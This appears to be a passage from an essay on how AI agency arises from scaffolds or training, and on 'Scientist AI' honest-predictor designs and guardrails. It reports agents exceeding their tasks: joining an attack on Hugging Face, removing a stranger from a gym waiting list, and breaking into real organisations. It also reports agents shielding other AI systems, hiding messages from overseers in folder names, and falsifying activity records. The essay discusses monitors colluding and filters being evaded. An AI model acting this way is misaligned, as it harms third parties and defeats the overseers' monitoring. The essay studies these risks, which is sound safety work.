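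Yang and colleagues also checked where the improvement came from. Across 1,500 runs, the agent built from the improved model solved 718 problems and the one built from the base model solved 578. Of the 140 extra successes, 121 were already correct at the first complete repair, and 19 came from testing and revising afterwards. Most of the agent's gain therefore came from better first repairs.

Persistence mattered on some problems. In one, a class in the mathematics library SymPy had lost a declaration, and the error appeared in a class that inherited from it. The pipeline version looked in the wrong file in all 40 attempts. The agent's first repair also failed, and its next command contained a syntax error. It then wrote a short script to check every parent class, found the one without the declaration, and fixed it. Agents built from earlier stages of the same model moved from file to file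 without finding the faulty class.

### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

In 2023 several people tried to predict which source of agency would matter more. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped start ARC Evals, argued in a post for sharing information about what language models can do, partly because agents built from human-readable steps seemed to him unusually safe. In the comments he predicted that the gaps between a model's snap judgement, its written reasoning and its use of tools would widen. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation, which trains the whole system on final results, would make at most a marginal difference.

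Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected developers to train agents by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments. He thought that if OpenAI wanted a good agent, it would do a lot of this training and then add a fairly simple scaffold that contributed little. He knew of no natural task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. Another commenter cited Voyager, a Minecraft agent, as a counterexample, because its developers had shown that each of its parts helped. This commenter agreed that trained agents could be better, but expected someone to hack together a passable scaffold first because training is expensive. The commenter thought the gap would probably close later.

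Habryka was right about where the effort would go. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) lists four leading coding models whose developers added a stage of training on agentic and other long documents between general training and final tuning. This stage often uses hundreds of billions of tokens. In the paper's experiment on an NVIDIA model, training on 100 billion such tokens raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.7% to 63.5% after identical final tuning. When the researchers left out the agents' runs, which made up a tenth of the material, the score was 60.5%. Their full collection has over a million runs from more than ten scaffolds, and they filtered out unfinished runs, malformed tool calls and repetitive loops.

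He was also largely right about simple scaffolds, as the hundred-line mini-SWE-agent shows, but not about how much scaffolds matter. Moving GPT-5.4 from one scaffold to another changed its score on CORE-Bench by 44 points.

Christiano's word "marginal" looks wrong if it covers all agentic training, but is harder to judge if it means only training on final results. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen 3-32B by imitation and it scored 49.5%, while two projects that used reinforcement learning on the same model got 39.4% and 42.2%. Christiano had suggested using readable steps to improve performance and then training the model on the output, which is close to what Shen and colleagues did. But imitation requires a teacher, and Shen and colleagues concede that the strongest models may be able to improve only through reinforcement learning. Christiano's prediction about written reasoning has held up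 well, as the adding task showed.

The commenter who expected makeshift scaffolds to come first was right about the order. Auto-GPT and Voyager appeared in 2023, and search systems such as Land's still briefly outperformed the best single models in 2026. Training a frontier agent remains very expensive, but a small team can now fine-tune a useful one for a few thousand dollars.

### The amended argument

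In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) issued guidelines on how to find out what a model can do after plausible improvements. METR tells evaluators to carry out "at least basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency" before the test. Otherwise, the test would understate the danger if someone published or stole the weights, or if an employee modified them.

The guidelines divide the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A failure is "spurious" if a little training or a better scaffold would remove it in almost any task. Examples are submitting an answer without checking it, describing a job instead of doing it, and refusing on ethical grounds. Evaluators should fix such failures or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious remedy, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of its goal. A third group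 is habits that help in some tasks and hurt in others, such as checking every step.

The guidelines describe these categories as informed but untested guesses. Qin and colleagues' results fit them fairly well. The trained version of MiMo-V2.5 almost never left the code unchanged, as one would expect if that failure were spurious. It revised after a failed test much more often than before training, but still in fewer than two-thirds of cases, so part of that weakness may be real.

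The third premise of the scaffold argument, that a predictor in a loop pursues its goal competently, is often false and should be weakened. Where a scaffold isn't enough, modest further training may supply the missing habits, provided the model already has most of the necessary knowledge and skill. The evidence for this weaker premise is much better, at least for programming. If a few thousand dollars and some recorded runs can turn a model into an agent, then "non-agentic" describes only one copy of the weights, and anyone who can train another copy can make that copy an agent.

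Access to the weights therefore matters more than it did in the original argument. A user of a hosted model can put a scaffold around it, but only the provider can retrain it. The provider can refuse to do so, or offer fine-tuning and inspect the data customers send. It can also watch for suspicious requests and cut off accounts. These controls don't work for openly released weights, because the developer can't recall them and users can train the model both to act as an agent and to stop refusing requests.

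Keeping weights on a company's servers offers less protection if someone steals them, and it doesn't stop people from using a hosted agent's runs to train another model. Yang and colleagues trained an open model on SWE-smith's runs, which came from Claude 3.7, a hosted model. A hosted model that only answers questions would provide fewer complete runs to copy. Its answers could still improve the open model, though, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model that gives better answers needs less training to become an agent.

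## What a non-agentic model still guarantees

A developer who calls a model non-agentic may be promising any of three things:

- The model has no goals of its own.
- No system built on the model pursues goals.
- Nobody can cheaply build a dangerous agent from the model.

The scaffold argument defeats the promise about systems, because a hundred lines of code around a text predictor make a system that works towards whatever its task string describes, even if badly.

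The guarantee against dangerous agents weakens as the model becomes more capable. ChaosGPT made no progress toward its harmful goal, but a much better predictor in the same loop might achieve a great deal, especially where a program can test each attempt. Because the guarantee depends on the model's limited capability, developers have to check it again for every new version.

A scaffold doesn't affect the promise about the model itself. The program calls the weights but never changes them, so if they contained no goals before, they contain none afterwards. (Fine-tuning is different, because it does change them.)

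### Why a model without goals is useful

Suppose a house buyer hires a surveyor who earns a commission if the sale goes through. The surveyor has a reason to leave a damp wall out of the report, and fifty accurate reports on other houses don't prove that this one is honest. A surveyor on a flat fee may miss the damp but has no reason to hide it, so past accuracy is a fair guide to the next report.

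A model with hidden goals could answer accurately for years and then slant the one answer that affects its goals. A model without goals still makes mistakes, but they don't serve a goal, so users can measure how often it is wrong on past questions and expect roughly the same rate on similar ones.

The difference especially matters when one AI system judges another. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Safety* quotes the reasoning of one agent before the attack. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but concluded, "Peers doing it. We should continue." The paper also mentions models that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. A monitor with similar training might accept the same excuse or cover for the agents it watches, whereas a predictor with no stake in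 the result has no motive to do either.

### The 2025 design of Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an attempt to design such a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a version with two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and only one implies that a drug is dangerous, the probability it gives for danger reflects both.

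The paper argues that people could lose control of an AI only if it has all three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world). Scientist AI has the intelligence but no lasting goals, and it can only return a probability. Its training aims at a single correct value for each question, so it has no room to choose a more convenient one.

A scaffold adds the pillars of agency that the model lacks, and the paper acknowledges that a user could build one around Scientist AI. The paper proposes using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, but adds that preventing misuse requires laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

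The paper also considers how agency might arise without a scaffold. A system trained for long-run accuracy could improve its score by making the world more predictable, so developers train the model on a fixed set of data instead. A forecast can also make itself come true, for instance by discouraging one candidate's voters before an election. A user can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

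Contradictory questions are a subtler problem because any answer to them satisfies the training objective. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, which is zero divided by zero if X is impossible. A hidden agent could choose answers that influence people, so the paper recommends keeping questions consistent.

One of the theories might also contain a hidden goal. The paper replies that each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. But the penalty could be small, because a theory that explains human writing must already describe people pursuing goals, and a hidden goal could reuse much of that description. The paper says this threat needs more research.

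Requests for plans are the most relevant case because a scaffold makes them constantly. The paper warns that these requests could bring back dangerous intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, even if nobody rewarded the model for pursuing them.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the design into a formal argument. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Its training data separates facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, from claims. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a certain person made at a certain time, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The Predictor is designed to explain what people write without learning to imitate it, and to treat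 a liar's text only as evidence about the liar.

The other main feature is consequence-invariant training. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast the results. He can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the match. To rule this out, no part of the training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers can add later events to the data for a new version, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training doesn't favour one effect over another.

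This rule also restricts the developer, and most companies would find it hard to keep. Suppose a company trains five versions of a predictor and keeps the one whose customers most often renew their subscriptions. The company has then selected a predictor by its consequences, so the safety argument no longer applies.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Swapping some possible futures for others that were equally probable beforehand, while leaving the past unchanged, turns a predictor into a swapped counterpart, and the training must treat the two alike.

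In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces a probability of "up" between 25% and 75%, and that becomes the real probability. Every such announcement is accurate, so a predictor required only to be accurate could steer the number to 10 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to 10. If it pushes the number up from −5, it must push it down equally hard from 5, but reaching 10 requires an upward push from both. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist.

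### The formal claim

Real training stops before a predictor is perfect, and the remaining errors could in principle combine to cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers.

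They first group predictors by training loss, which measures how far the answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, when the weights are random. C is the most by which training multiplies that share. At every stage of training,

```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, because nobody can yet compute either quantity.

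The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

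Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors are often far from independent, as when o4-mini kept making the same copying mistake in the checkers puzzle. A guardrail that wrongly treats one kind of flattery as harmless could pass all 10,000 replies because of that single fault. Bengio and colleagues concede in their appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

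The case for a small C is that nothing in the training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible but still an assumption, and the theorem follows from it in a few lines of algebra. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

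The argument also depends on a neutral set of data and an ideal predictor that would recognise the hazard from that data. It assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable effect. The paper specifies what the system for separating facts from claims must do, but doesn't provide a finished one. The Predictor has to start from random weights, not from an existing language model, so the formal argument doesn't cover the base models that people have put in loops so far.

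### Bengio and colleagues' answers to objections

One objection is that an optimiser with its own aims might form inside the network even though nothing rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues argue that its harmful answers would have to form a coordinated pattern, and that such patterns are rare. Their reply therefore depends on R being small.

A model might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. To reduce this risk, a component called the Explainer proposes reasons in ordinary sentences, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Training penalises reasons that don't fit together or don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might still encode beliefs that can't be expressed in words. A hidden optimiser could then give sensible explanations for most answers and distort only those about safety. Against this possibility, Bengio and colleagues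 again rely on coordinated errors being rare.

Self-fulfilling forecasts remain difficult even with honest training. If a predictor publicly forecasts that a bank will probably collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. A forecast that the bank is sound may also come true. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose between such forecasts by explicit criteria, such as preferring the safer one. The choice still influences the world, but people can read the rule behind it.

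The last objection is that the ideal probabilities can't be calculated exactly, so every real Predictor will be an approximation. Bengio and colleagues accept this and recommend withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. They argue that approximation makes the Predictor less accurate but doesn't give it a reason to steer the world. That seems right, and it is the clearest example of how a model can lack goals and still be wrong.

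### An agent built from an honest predictor

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero is now researching such systems. The following loop would turn even a perfect Predictor, Q, into part of an agent:

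```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    options = propose_actions(goal, history)
    for each option:
        score = Q(goal is reached | history, option is carried out)
    run the option with the highest score
    add the result to history
```

This is Karnofsky's 2011 tool, except that it runs the chosen option instead of displaying it. A small language model could propose the options. The Predictor might also be able to propose them itself, since Bengio and colleagues argue that, in principle, users could recover ordinary next-word prediction from its answers. Q answers every question honestly and has no goal in its weights, but the system as a whole pursues one.

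A case in *AI Safety* shows how this could go wrong. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man hadn't asked for this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

An honest predictor should output "yes" when asked whether removing that person would move the man up. The loop above would then remove the person. The combined system can therefore exploit a badly stated goal even if the model's weights contain no goals. A guardrail could stop it, but only if its designers had thought to list harm to other customers.

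### Whether a filter can catch everything

In LawZero's example of how the guardrail would work, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that answer, the program has the Predictor estimate the chance that it would lead to a listed harm, and compares this with the chance of such harm if the user gets no answer. The estimated risk is 30%, so the program withholds the answer.

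Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that no outside filter can reliably catch harmful prompts or outputs for every model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that some language models accept harmful prompts that no fast filter can tell from harmless ones. They hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the large model can solve but a filter with much less computing power can't. They prove a similar result for harmful outputs, which even a filter with more computing power than the model can miss.

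Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't build an intelligent model and rely on a separate filter for judgement. They apply this to Scientist AI's use as a guardrail. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent it checks, some harmful prompts can get past it. If it is equally capable, they see no reason to use the untrusted agent.

The proofs show only that such models can exist; ordinary models may not behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, but point out that attackers stole over $60 million in 2016 through a software flaw that had once seemed just as artificial. A filter that stops most attacks is still useful if nobody relies on it alone.

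An untrusted agent is also worth using alongside an equally capable predictor. Training may have made the agent better at the practical work, while the predictor can check its proposals without sharing its aims. But a predictor with no motive to hide a danger may still fail to detect it, and Ball and colleagues' result applies to such failures.

### The choice not to build an agent

People can use a non-agentic model without creating an agent, even though anyone can add a scaffold that could turn it into one. A hospital can ask a predictor without goals about drug interactions and worry only about whether the answer is correct. If training has put goals into a model's weights, the hospital can't remove them by running the model in a simpler program.

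A laboratory could also allow scaffolds around its weaker predictors and use the strongest one only for single questions until it has better tests. Tallinn and Gwern gave good reasons to expect that competition and demand will often push people to build the agent anyway. But people still make that decision, and laws and contracts can influence it.

Agency that comes from a scaffold may be easier to inspect than agency that comes from training. Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, another AI risk researcher, have both taken this view. An operator can read the scaffold's goal and stored notes, and can stop the program between any two calls to the model. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same advantage when they require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes.

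However, the most important part of a decision may still be unreadable. In the loop above, an inspector can see that the program chose the option with the highest score, but not why the network gave it that score. If hiding an action from the operators would help the system reach its goal, an accurate predictor would give that option a high score, even though the predictor itself isn't trying to hide anything.

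People also have to read the records in time. According to *AI Safety*, an OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised communication between agents in late May 2026, but security monitoring didn't prompt a wider investigation until 19 July. The agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service after a breakdown, and the agents then began to write messages in folder names.

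Some agents also developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. An inspector who reads only the agent's own record would miss it, so *AI Safety* recommends a separate monitor that receives a copy of every action and that the agent can't write to.

Scaffolds are easier to inspect for ordinary engineering faults, which an engineer can find and correct without understanding the network's weights. In another case in the paper, the fault was a configuration error that left Anthropic's test machines connected to the public internet, and agents told they were in a simulation broke into three real organisations.

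### Who controls the scaffold

The guardrail is part of the scaffold, so whoever controls the scaffold decides whether the guardrail runs. Who controls the scaffold depends on where the weights are stored.

| Access to the weights | Who can add a loop | Who can remove the guardrail | Who can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal to the company | staff | staff | staff |
| Hosted for customers | staff and customers | staff | staff |
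| Openly released | anyone | anyone | anyone |

An internal model has the fewest users, but they may have the strongest reasons to build an agent, since an agent could speed up their research. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they have built one. The company's promise about systems is then only a promise about its own conduct, which needs outside auditors or the law to be credible.

To the provider of a hosted model, a scaffold may look like a customer who asks many questions. The provider's guardrail can use earlier questions as context, which may reveal a harmful plan that someone is assembling in pieces. But a customer can spread the questions over several accounts, or ask another model the ones that look harmless. Bengio and colleagues leave open how best to limit the combined risk of many answers.

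Customers also can't confirm for themselves that a hosted model has no goals. Consequence-invariance is a property of the training process, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to certify from behaviour alone. Someone independent would have to examine the data, the training program and how the company chose which version to release.

Open release makes the weights easier to study, but it also lets anyone run the Predictor without the guardrail. The developer can still promise that the original weights have no goals, which helps people who want honest forecasts or a monitor for their own agents. That promise doesn't protect anyone from a user who wants accurate forecasts for a harmful plan. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to keep the weights private as the Predictor improves.
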